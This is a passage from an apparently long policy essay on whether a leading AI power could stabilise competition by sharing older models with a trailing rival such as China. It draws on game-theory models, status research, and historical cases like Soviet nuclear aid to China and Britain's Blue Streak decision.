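A trailing state's research programme also helps to keep the leader sharing, because the leader in Stafford and Trager's game shares only to prevent a return to racing. Closing the laboratories could quickly weaken the threat of racing. In their worked example, the leader shares with a rival that has a 24% chance of winning a race but not with one that has a 17% chance. If closing its laboratories cut the first rival's chance of a discovery in each period from 40% to 30%, its chance of winning would fall to about 7%, and the leader would stop sharing.

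The trailing state therefore has two reasons to hedge, because keeping a reduced programme limits the damage if deliveries stop and makes the leader less likely to stop them. The second benefit makes hedging worthwhile at a lower risk of a cut-off than if the programme served only as insurance. If the programme cut the yearly chance of losing deliveries from 3% to 1%, and a cut-off would cost the state 500, it could justify spending up to 10 a year for that effect alone.

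A leader that wanted a stable agreement would have to let the trailing state keep its laboratories, and might even prefer that, because they make the leader's promise believable. But the leader would also want the trailing state's programme to stay well behind the frontier, since its researchers could use the delivered models to overtake the leader.

Aarne and Petrie describe a different source of leverage. Each group of states could hold the power to disable much of the others' AI computing, through chips that need a regularly renewed licence. They don't expect states to use this veto often, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to use it to negotiate for slower development or shared technology, even if it had no research programme. However, the leader would have to install the controls before it gained a decisive advantage, and would have to trust its rival not to disable the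 leader's hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute.

### How could the leader tell hedging from racing?

American analysts already have trouble interpreting China's AI programme. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that China sees several races and is concentrating on spreading AI through its economy. The United States is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that many people in American AI circles find it hard to believe that China isn't pursuing AGI too, and wonder whether its work on applications hides an AGI programme.

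Most insiders the newspaper consulted think Beijing's emphasis on applications is genuine. Remler doubts that it was a choice, because the leaders of top Chinese laboratories say they lack computing power. He thinks China would race harder if it could. The same modest training runs could therefore come from a state that is hedging, one that is racing with too few chips, or one that has little interest in the frontier. These states would behave differently once the leader delivered better models or relaxed chip controls, and that is when the leader would most need to know which kind it faced.

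An agreement could avoid the question of intentions by limiting the size of the hedge. For example, it could cap the computing that the trailing state uses for training and require inspections of the data centres involved. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie discuss could verify a limit on a training run without revealing everything else a chip was doing. But they point out that better algorithms get more from the same amount of computing, so the state's programme could improve within the limit. A government could also claim that chips had gone missing and use them in secret, unless the agreement provided a way to refuse those chips a licence to operate.

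The right size for the hedge is also difficult to choose. A programme too weak to produce anything competitive would reassure the leader but give it little reason to keep sharing. One strong enough to threaten a return to racing would be a serious danger if the threat were real. In Stafford and Trager's example, the chances of winning fall so steeply that the range of sizes between these two might be narrow.

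Inspectors can determine whether a programme exceeds the permitted size, but they can't remove the commitment problem. Friedman objects to Plan A on these grounds, arguing that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. A trailing state could verify that the leader had made every delivery so far and still expect it to stop after a breakthrough.

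### Sabotage and preventive attack

A trailing state that doesn't trust the promise and lacks the resources to race could instead try to stop the leader by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack, cutting the power to a data centre, or bombing it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

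Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could instead keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI, so it would hold back. To make this safer, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of these sites to avoid mistakes.

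This threat could help enforce lagged sharing. A state that had let its laboratories decline could still punish a leader that stopped deliveries, provided it acted before the leader's advantage became decisive. To do that, it would need to know about models it had not yet received. If it learned about a breakthrough only when the delivery was due, it might be too late to act, so a longer lag would encourage it to attack on suspicion.

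War between nuclear powers could be too destructive for a preventive attack to make sense. In the worked example above, fighting destroyed 20% of the benefits, and attacking was still worthwhile because the trailing state's power was about to fall suddenly. If fighting destroyed 80%, attacking would be worth only 1.0 to the trailing state and waiting about 1.2, even though its chance of winning was about to fall from 50% to 10%. Preventive attack is therefore tempting mainly if the trailing state thinks it can keep the attack small.

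Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, write that a preventive attack could be a laggard's last hope of avoiding permanent military inferiority. They call the claim that such an attack could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war "hotly contested". The leader might not know whether a cyberattack on a data centre was the whole operation or the start of a larger one.

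Plan A would place each country's data centres where the other could destroy them, and Friedman doubts that this would make anyone safer. A state that loses some of its nuclear missiles in a surprise attack can usually still retaliate with the rest, but data centres don't survive in that way. They are also valuable, so he expects that a crisis or false alarm would tempt someone to seize or destroy them first. His criticism also applies to a lag treaty enforced by sabotage, although the leader could reduce the danger by spreading its computing across more sites.

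Lagged sharing narrows the gap in power that would make an attack on the leader worthwhile. But a delivered model that can find software flaws could help the recipient plan a cyberattack on the leader's laboratories, especially if the laboratories had been slow to fix such flaws.

### Would parity be easier to trust?

If second place leaves the trailing state exposed to a sudden breakthrough, both states could instead advance together, as Plan A proposes. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

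Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move these chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit. Companies could still train models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raised together, and anyone could use the results. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*.

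China would gain more from such a tie than from lagged sharing, because it is currently behind. It would also have less need to hedge, because the plan prevents either country from training a decisive model first, except with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one with hidden chips would take more than a decade.

Plan A also tries to stop other differences from growing, because a country that made better use of the same AI could become far more powerful. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they started level, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties could monitor. A lag treaty has no such provision, so a state could receive every model on time and still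 fall hopelessly behind.

Goldstein and Salib also want parity, but through one institution. They consider a simpler arrangement in which each country shares its frontier models with the other, but reject it because a state could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. Lagged sharing has the same weakness, and the deception is easier because the recipient already expects an inferior model.

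The proposed solution is a joint laboratory that would combine leading American and Chinese developers and receive both governments' AI investment. It would hire the best researchers and build the largest stock of chips, so that neither country could easily make something better elsewhere. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two governments would also divide the computing needed to run it roughly equally. Otherwise the country with more chips could run many more copies, a problem that lagged sharing does not solve.

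A joint laboratory would make secret progress harder, but it would not fully solve the commitment problem. Whichever government controlled the site could seize the computers and staff in a crisis, so each state would probably keep some researchers outside the project, much as it would under a lag treaty.

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is political. He thinks the terms that would attract Beijing (access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier) would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Lagged sharing is a possible compromise, since it keeps the leader ahead and limits the gap, but the two governments would still have to agree on the limit.

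Suppose the leader would need six months to turn a breakthrough into a permanent advantage. The trailing state would then be safe only if it lagged by less than six months. A leader that mainly wanted the chance to win permanently would insist on a longer lag, so no lag would suit both states. But if the leader mainly wanted three months to repair the software flaws that its new model had found, any lag between three and six months could work. Friedman's objection is therefore stronger against a leader that wants dominance than against one that wants time for defence.

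Aarne and Petrie discuss another compromise, which they call a sovereignty guarantee. The leader keeps its advantage in AI but promises not to use it to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A lag treaty could include this promise, or the leader could offer to share the dangerous technology, as Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence. Verifying the promise would be extremely difficult, since inspectors might have to monitor the leader's entire research system for weapons that nobody had yet imagined.

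Aarne and Petrie also expect the two sides to want different agreements at different times. A state that is falling behind has more bargaining power now than it will later, so it should press early for an agreement that preserves the balance of power. The leader would prefer to keep its advantage and offer the narrower guarantee. If Beijing came to believe the gap would widen, it might therefore reject a trailing position and demand parity while it could still threaten to race.

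Beijing's preference for independence, which it showed in carmaking, could also keep its AI programme going, even if the guarantee convinced it that there was no chance of a cut-off. Friedman says Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a less capable system of their own, because the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

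He recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, backed by laws that could survive a change of leader. He also suggests a notice period for withdrawal, which would directly reduce the need to hedge. For example, a year's notice before deliveries ended could let the trailing state rebuild its programme and cut its loss from 500 to 200. The full programme, costing 25, would then be worthwhile only if the yearly risk exceeded 12.5%, and the reduced one only if it exceeded 2.5%. But a leading state with a decisive advantage could ignore the notice period as easily as the rest of the treaty.

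## Does being second matter to a great power in itself?

A trailing state might trust the guarantee completely, feel safe, and still object to being second. Status is a state's recognised rank among other states, so sharing AI after a delay can spread wealth but not status. The deliveries make the trailing state richer and perhaps safer, but its government publicly accepts second place with no end date when it signs the treaty. Research suggests that governments care about rank, although it's hard to separate this from their concern for security. China's government seems to care more about using AI widely and not depending on foreigners than about building the most capable model, which would leave less racing for a guarantee to prevent.

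### Why states can't share status

Political scientists have only recently defined status precisely enough to measure it. One of the main attempts is Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*, which Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*. In the summary by Barry O'Neill, one of the reviewers, Renshon defines a state's status in a group as what the members believe about its position on whatever they value, such as military strength. Members defer more to those in higher positions, and each member must believe that the others see the ranking the same way. Because status depends on these shared beliefs, a state can't hold high status in secret, as it could wealth or military strength.

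If two states' AI models both double in value, both states are better off, but neither moves up in rank, because one can rise only if the other falls.

This changes the earlier example, in which delivering an older model turned the rival's own programme into a net loss of 10. Suppose it is worth another 12 to the rival for the world to recognise it as the leader's equal. The programme then brings a net gain of 2, so racing is worthwhile again. Delivering the older model doesn't reduce the 12, because a state gets no credit for a model someone else built.

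Renshon treats status as a simple ranking, in which the size of the gap between first and second makes no difference. O'Neill disagrees, arguing that states can defer to one another by degrees, so the size of the gap may matter. That would help lagged sharing. If a close second place brought recognition worth 6, drawing level would add only 6 more, and the programme would make a net loss of 4. The guarantee would then satisfy the rival, provided other countries gave the rival credit for a model it had received from abroad.

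How a state reacts to being second also depends heavily on whom it compares itself with. *Challenges from Below* (2021) summarises two common explanations of why rising powers become dissatisfied. One is that the established powers refuse to recognise them as equals, and the other is that they measure themselves against the established powers. A guaranteed trailing position would leave China far ahead of every country except the United States, but that is little comfort if the United States is the only country Beijing considers a peer.

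### Imitating, competing or excelling at something else

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) applies social identity theory to China and Russia. In this psychological theory, groups try to see themselves as distinctive and good. An Air University Press review of Larson and Shevchenko's later work defines three ways a low-ranked group can respond to its position. Under social mobility, it imitates the higher-ranked group in the hope of joining it. Under social competition, it tries to equal or beat that group. Under social creativity, it turns a supposed weakness into a strength.

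A state trailing in AI could adopt the leader's models and safety rules and ask for a seat in the institutions that write those rules, race for the frontier, or try to be first in something else, such as robots or cheap models that anyone can download. Lagged sharing fits best with the first option, mobility, but mobility is attractive because it offers a way into the top rank, and the treaty would rule that out.

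*Prestige Matters*, an April 2010 policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko, describes how China and Russia changed strategy. In the 1990s the Clinton administration made their entry to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the G7 conditional on progress towards democracy and free markets. Both states carried out reforms but remained outside, and then tried competing. China tested missiles in the Taiwan Strait, which frightened its neighbours, and Russia failed to find partners for an alliance against the United States. Both then looked for prestige in ways that didn't challenge American power. China joined regional organisations and sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and President George W. Bush responded with formal summits and high-level "strategic dialogues".

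Russia got less in return for cooperating. After the attacks of September 2001 it shared intelligence, accepted American bases in Central Asia and withdrew from a listening post in Cuba. But the Bush administration didn't treat it as a partner, and invaded Iraq without consulting it. In August 2008 Russia sent troops into Georgia. On this reading, a state that cooperates without receiving recognition eventually stops cooperating. Larson and Shevchenko recommend regular consultation, summits and shared leadership of new institutions, because these symbolise political equality. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 is one such step.

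The brief is sixteen years old, and both countries have since become much more confrontational. Larson and Shevchenko could say this happened because the United States never gave either country enough recognition, but a sceptic could reply that recognition was never their main goal.

*Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) asks why Russia has sought status more aggressively than China and argues that a state's willingness to take risks for status depends on whether its power is rising or declining. If China has been patient because it expects to keep rising, a treaty that fixed it in second place could remove the reason for its patience.

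### Blocked ambitions and the Japanese navy

Steven Ward, another political scientist, argues that when a rising power concludes that others will never grant it the rank it wants, hardliners who want to reject the international order gain support at home. Moderates lose their best argument, which is that working within that order will eventually succeed. Ward has also criticised the use of social identity theory in this field. In the original psychology, social mobility means a person leaving a low-ranked group for a higher one, which a country can't do. He therefore doubts that the theory supports the usual conclusion that accommodating a rising power's ambitions will calm it.

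Imperial Japan, one of Ward's cases, for a time had something close to a guaranteed trailing position in battleships. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. *The Delusion of Peak China*, in *Foreign Affairs*, cites the Washington conference as evidence that rising powers often cooperate. It also cites social psychology research that found groups cooperate more in a hierarchy that allows upward movement and has fair, transparent procedures.

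Japan kept to the treaty's battleship ratio for more than a decade. In 1934 it demanded equality, and when Britain and the United States refused, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The ratio had not changed, but a later Japanese government would no longer tolerate the second place that an earlier one had accepted. Status was only part of the reason. Japanese naval planners had long believed they needed a fleet at least 70% as large as America's to defend the country, and the treaty allowed them 60%.

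A state could change its mind about a lag treaty in the same way. A lag treaty would also be less open than the Washington treaty, since its purpose is to stop the second state from rising. Fair procedures could still help. If both states negotiated the delivery schedule and set a date for reviewing the lag, the arrangement would look less like a rank that one had imposed on the other.

### What the statistics show

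Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, tested whether states that receive less status than they think they deserve start more conflicts. He inferred status from diplomatic representation. Countries have limited money for diplomacy and send representatives to the places they consider important, so a state that hosts many of them probably ranks high. He gave more weight to representatives from high-ranking countries, using a method like Google's for ranking web pages. He used a second method to sort countries into communities of peers, based on which ones exchanged diplomats.

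A state has a status deficit if it ranks lower on this measure than its material capabilities would suggest. Renshon found that states with deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and militarised disputes, and that deficits within a state's own community mattered most. Starting a conflict also seemed to help, as states that did so gained status over the following five and ten years. Joslyn Barnhart points out in the roundtable that winning added only moderately to the gain.

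Renshon backed this up with experiments. He had people play a game in which putting in more money never paid off, and those he prompted to think about threats to their status put in more anyway. A group of elites did the same. Feeling powerful largely protected people from the effect, and feeling powerless made it stronger.

The results are weakest for major powers, the states that matter here. Kathleen Powers notes that among them, status deficits within the community seemed to have no effect on how often states started disputes, and she calls the major-power results unstable. Robert Trager, who co-authored the model of lagged sharing discussed earlier, raises the more basic problem that a state counts as dissatisfied when it has a lot of power and little status, so some of the apparent effect of dissatisfaction could be an effect of power. Renshon also measures conflict, and a government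 might resent second place enough to threaten a neighbour without funding a larger AI programme, or fund the programme without threatening a neighbour.

Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War is closer to a technology race. Renshon argues that Germany wanted recognition as a world power and built its fleet partly to pressure Britain into granting it. Jack Levy, who introduces the roundtable, points out that by 1912 Germany could not mount a serious challenge at sea, so it abandoned the race on its own initiative and moved the money back to its army. Germany cared intensely about rank, but it still gave up when racing became too expensive and it had a more urgent use for the money. This suggests that concern for status makes a state willing to spend more before it quits a race, but not to spend without limit.

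A state that can't win the main contest may also look for one it can win. O'Neill describes the weapons that Vladimir Putin unveiled in March 2018, including a nuclear-powered torpedo that could destroy an American port. Russia could already do that with its missiles, so the torpedo changed nothing strategically. But the United States had nothing like it, and O'Neill thinks its appeal was probably prestige.

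### Is it really about security?

It is hard to tell whether a government is seeking status or security, because almost anything it does for status could also make it safer, and leaders use words such as honour, prestige and reputation interchangeably. Levy and colleagues discuss an example from 24 July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that Russia would have to "take second place among the Powers" if it failed to protect Serbia. Renshon takes this warning as evidence that the crisis was mostly about status. In an article with William Mulligan, Levy concluded instead that Russian leaders feared a shift in the balance of power. On 25 July, Sazonov reported to the tsar that the balance was in serious danger, and said little about honour.

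A leading state designing a treaty needs different remedies depending on whether its rival is motivated by security or by equal rank. If the rival fears for its security, it wants a shorter lag, a promise about nuclear deterrence or a notice period. If it wants equal rank, it will object to a three-month lag almost as much as to a twelve-month one.

The clearest objection from inside a government to permanent second place mixes the two. India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and later that year Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He criticized the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement to which Stafford and Trager compare their bargain. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise never to acquire them. Singh called the result "a sort of international nuclear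 apartheid".

Singh objected most to the treaty's permanence. It originally had a fixed term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Singh wrote that India, which had first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could have kept the option of building weapons without openly doing so in a world that had not formally legitimised them. He argued that this became impossible once the five countries' privilege had no end date. He also asked why India's weapons should be dangerous if the five countries' weapons made those countries safer, and concluded that it was "impossible to have two standards for national security".

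But Singh said that India's motive was security. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and he accused it of supplying Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology. He denied that domestic politics played any part, arguing that one simple, low-yield device would have been enough to please voters, whereas India had tested a range of designs. He also wrote that being a nuclear weapons state was not "a status for others to grant".

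Other observers gave more weight to the motives he played down. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests both to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security and to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that, before the tests, relations with China had improved and the nuclear threat to India had fallen. Some analysts point to electoral calculations, coalition-building within the bureaucracy, and the ideologies of the governing party and India's strategic experts. A government adviser defending a controversial decision to foreign readers had good reason to stress security, so his essay is better evidence of which arguments Indian leaders thought respectable than of why they acted.

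Most countries accepted the nuclear order that Singh rejected. He names only India, Israel and Pakistan as undeclared nuclear states outside the treaty. He thought most of the others accepted it because a nuclear power protected them, and that only Africa and southern Asia lacked such protection. If he is right, states will tolerate a permanently lower rank when another state protects them. China has no such protector against the United States and wouldn't want one.

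Lagged sharing is more generous than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the lower-ranked state eventually gets the technology. Singh's argument still partly applies, because a leader that says its rival needs only last year's model has to explain why it needs this year's model itself. A fixed term, after which the two states would renegotiate, would answer part of his objection.

### Is China trying to be first?

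China's official goals include leadership in AI. In 2017 the government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a 2018 speech to Chinese scientists, Xi Jinping said that China could not get key core technologies by asking for, buying or begging for them. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. The new plan calls for winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" and for "self-reliant, controllable" AI components that don't depend on the United States.

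A state can lead in AI by using it best, and it can be self-reliant while in second place. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI but want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. He interprets the 2017 plan accordingly. He notes that in 2014 China also set out to lead the world in every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030, so ambitions of this kind are common in its industrial policy.

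In Chan's account, China is running several other races, in efficient models, adoption and putting AI into machines. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China spends much less on computing than the United States. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned to put over $53 billion into AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

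AGI is a small part of the five-year plan. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, reports that the plan encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", and that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI. She infers that officials consider it a worthwhile long-term pursuit but don't want the country to stake everything on it. Chorzempa describes a common view of Chinese developers as "fast followers", who let American companies work out how to reach new capabilities and then spread cheaper, open models. He also finds the two governments' plans strikingly similar, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its progress.

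Anthropic disagrees about China's aims. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) states that the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power". It cites tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips, and Chinese military strategists who see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the paper's recommendations that the US government tighten chip controls, restrict Chinese access to American models and promote exports of American AI. Its account may still be right, but most of its evidence would also fit a government that wants strong AI without needing to have the best.

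Anthropic warns that China could gain a great deal from second place. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts in its favour. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months to prevent this. A government that expected to benefit so much from following closely would have little reason to pay for frontier development, and lagged sharing with a short delay would give it the same position.

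It is unclear whether China trails by choice or because it has to. Chan cites both the government's priorities and a shortage of chips and capital. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, thinks China would race harder if it could. Beijing's aims could change if American models became much more dangerous. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

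### Less racing to remove

If China is mostly following, a guaranteed trailing position can't reduce its racing by much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trailing state spends 100 a year on AI, with 60 going to using it, 25 to replacing foreign suppliers and 15 to overtaking the leader. A guarantee that completely ended the attempt to overtake would save only 15. It wouldn't reduce the spending on replacing foreign suppliers, and might increase it, because a state that values self-reliance would also want to be able to replace whatever the guarantee supplied.

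A rival that trained few frontier models and concentrated on applications would look satisfied with second place. The leader could easily credit the treaty, though the rival would have behaved the same way without one.

A fast follower can use delivered models. It spends money on matching what the leader has already done, and deliveries discourage that kind of research most. But China trails so closely that delivered models would be useful to it only if the lag were short.

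The guarantee may be more useful as a precaution. A state that is content to follow today might start racing if the gap began to widen quickly, and a promise to limit the gap would give it less reason to. The leader would then be accepting a limit on its lead to prevent a future race, and nobody could easily tell afterwards whether that race would have happened without the guarantee.

Delivered models could also threaten the kind of status that China has been winning. The Chinese government boasts in its work report that Chinese models led the development of open-source AI around the world, and Chan says they have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This resembles social creativity, since China leads in openness while trailing in capability. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that what earns status can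 change, and suggests that green energy might become a new field of competition. If the world came to admire countries for spreading AI widely, second place in frontier models could become more tolerable. But if Chinese hospitals and ministries switched to a delivered American model, the government would lose domestic customers for the models it boasts about.

### Would a private delivery or a sale be less humiliating?

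A secret delivery would do less damage to the trailing state's status, because status depends on what others know. The state could run the model under its own name, and other countries would not see it accept a lower rank.

The secret would be hard to keep. Thousands of engineers would work with the weights, and some would recognise them. An American president would also have to explain to Congress why the country was giving models to China, and would probably want public credit for ending the race. If the secret got out, the trailing state would look inferior and dishonest.

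Secrecy also conflicts with the remedy that Larson and Shevchenko recommend, because recognition has to be public to raise a state's status. Barnhart notes that German leaders before 1914 wanted to publish any concessions they won from Britain and France, because secret concessions would not have made Germany look like a world power. The leading state could get around this by keeping the lag confidential and presenting the rest of the arrangement publicly as an exchange between equals. China might supply robotics technology or open models in return, so each country would get something it lacked. But other governments would still notice which country had the newer frontier models.

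Buying the older models would make the trailing state a customer, which is an ordinary position for a great power. China has bought foreign airliners for decades without obvious shame. The payments would also give the leader's companies some compensation for sharing. But it is less ordinary for a customer to be limited to last year's product because of its nationality, and the restriction would be public even if the price was fair. China's purchases of older American chips raise the same difficulty.

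Payment would not make a supplier more reliable either. Xi's 2018 remark grouped buying with begging, which suggests he worried more about depending on foreigners than about the embarrassment of asking. France had the money to buy Polaris missiles from the United States but still refused them. If a government wants independence, it will object to being supplied at all, and a more dignified arrangement will help only a little.

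## What did states do when offered a second-best weapon or technology?

States that received a second-best technology usually kept building their own if they could. Britain is the main exception. It gave up its long-range missile expecting to get an American one, but it kept making its own nuclear warheads. None of these offers matches lagged sharing exactly. The Soviet Union gave China missiles that its own army had retired, but the United States sold Britain a current weapon and offered the Soviet Union a defence that nobody had built. In each case, though, a state could rely on a stronger one for something it might have developed itself.

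### Old missiles and an old bomb for China

Soviet aid to China in the late 1950s is the closest precedent for lagged sharing. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces its history using Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants.

When Mao Zedong asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954, Khrushchev first suggested that China do without a bomb, since Soviet weapons already protected it, and spend its money on its economy. He offered a small research reactor instead. Three months later, the Chinese leadership approved a secret weapons programme.

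The Soviet Union became more generous in 1957, after Mao supported Khrushchev against senior colleagues who had tried to remove him. In an agreement of 15 October, it promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles.

The Soviet Union gave China technology well behind its own best. The R-2 missiles that reached China in December 1957 were an improved version of Germany's V-2 from the Second World War, and the Soviet army no longer used them. They could fly about 600 kilometres, while the Soviet Union had put Sputnik into orbit with a version of its new intercontinental missile eleven days before the agreement with China. Soviet experts were allowed to explain only a 1951 nuclear bomb design, and their leaders rejected a proposal to share a newer one. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's missile programme,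 concluded that Moscow meant to stay a substantial distance ahead and have China copy its "third line or outdated equipment".

In return for Soviet help, China mainly gave political support. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly backed Soviet positions on disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons until the late 1950s, while pursuing its own bomb. The agreement was meant to help China build weapons and did not require it to restrain its research, so it can't show whether an older weapon would satisfy a state that had promised to stop its own research.

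China's experience with the Soviet R-2 missile shows how much a state can learn from obsolete equipment. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen told Chinese soldiers that the R-2 was not advanced, but that as a teaching tool it would let them "avoid detours". The Soviet Union sent 103 specialists with the missiles, and 1,357 Chinese troops learned to use them within seven months.

Moscow found it hard to limit what its experts taught. Each was supposed to discuss only his own part of the 1951 bomb, and a missile officer who asked for guidance was told to answer no questions. Some experts received no instructions and were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. The Chinese tried to learn more than Moscow offered. According to a complaint reported to the KGB in December 1959, scientists in Beijing had questioned a visiting Soviet academician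 on classified subjects while showing him little of their own laboratories.

China was also slow to share in return. In 1958, it recovered an American Sidewinder missile that Taiwan's air force had fired, and the Soviet Union asked to examine it. China stalled for months, then handed over the missile badly reassembled and without its guidance sensor. Khrushchev was so angry that he withheld material on a newer Soviet missile, the R-12. A lag treaty that required the recipient to hand over its own improvements could cause a similar quarrel.

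### How the aid ended

The Soviet Union never delivered the promised bomb. In August 1958, China shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. Soviet officials told the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for the model bomb, then objected that the storeroom was not secure enough, while the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons.

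On 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery and would reconsider in two years. The stated reason was to avoid disrupting talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. By 23 August 1960, all the Soviet experts in China's nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete. Another nine shut down entirely because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials.

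The withdrawal slowed China's programme but did not stop it. On 5 November 1960, less than eleven weeks after the last experts left, China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of the R-2. In July 1959, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told officials to plan on eight years to develop an atomic bomb without Soviet help. China tested one on 16 October 1964, a little over five years later. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, more than a year before France did.

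Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet aid, and that ending the aid may have strengthened Mao's determination to have an independent force. A Soviet diplomat who served in Beijing later called the broken promise a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it.

A conditional guarantee has a serious problem because the threat to stop deliveries weakens as the recipient learns from them. The Soviet Union used that threat against China after training thousands of people. An AI leader might face the same difficulty after sharing a few generations of models, although model weights would arrive without the visiting experts and factory equipment that taught China so much.

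Khrushchev's political position also explains some of the timing. He shared most when he needed Mao's support at home, and Shen and Xia think much of the reason for the aid disappeared once his leadership was secure. A trailing state would therefore have to worry not only about a breakthrough but also that the leading state might stop sharing simply because it no longer needed anything from the recipient.

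### Britain drops its own missile

Britain gave up more of its own programme than China did, and it did so for a weapon still in development. On 13 April 1960, the defence minister, Harold Watkinson, told Parliament that Britain would stop developing Blue Streak, a long-range ballistic missile, as a weapon. Britain had spent about £65 million on it, and finishing it would have cost between £500 million and £600 million, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 April 1960 vol 621 cc1265-75* (1960). Watkinson expected Britain to buy Skybolt instead, an American ballistic missile intended for launch from bombers. The opposition's George Brown objected that Skybolt "does not yet exist" and that nobody could know whether it ever would.

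Skybolt was second best for Britain because it left Britain dependent on the United States, not because it was an older model. The US Air Force wanted the missile for its own bombers. Britain would order about 100 missiles if development succeeded and fit them with British warheads, according to a memorandum published with *Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*. In return, President Eisenhower wanted a base for American submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland.

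It is unclear how far the offer of Skybolt caused Britain to cancel Blue Streak. Watkinson justified the decision on the military ground that an enemy could now destroy missiles on fixed sites, and he denied that he was trying to save money. Macmillan also treated the fixed site as the main problem in *Memorandum From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, written before the announcement. But when he met President Kennedy at Nassau in December 1962, Macmillan said that Britain had been ready to drop Blue Streak if it could get anything else, according to an American record published by the National Security Archive (1962). The missile was probably in trouble already, and the American offer made it much easier to cancel.

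By then the United States was cancelling Skybolt too. It was late and over budget, and the United States had other missiles. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had planned to offer Britain three alternatives, one of which was for Britain to pay for the rest of Skybolt's development, according to the National Security Archive's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962). Hound Dog, a possible substitute, had less than half of Skybolt's 1,000-mile range, according to a newspaper report preserved by Papers Past.

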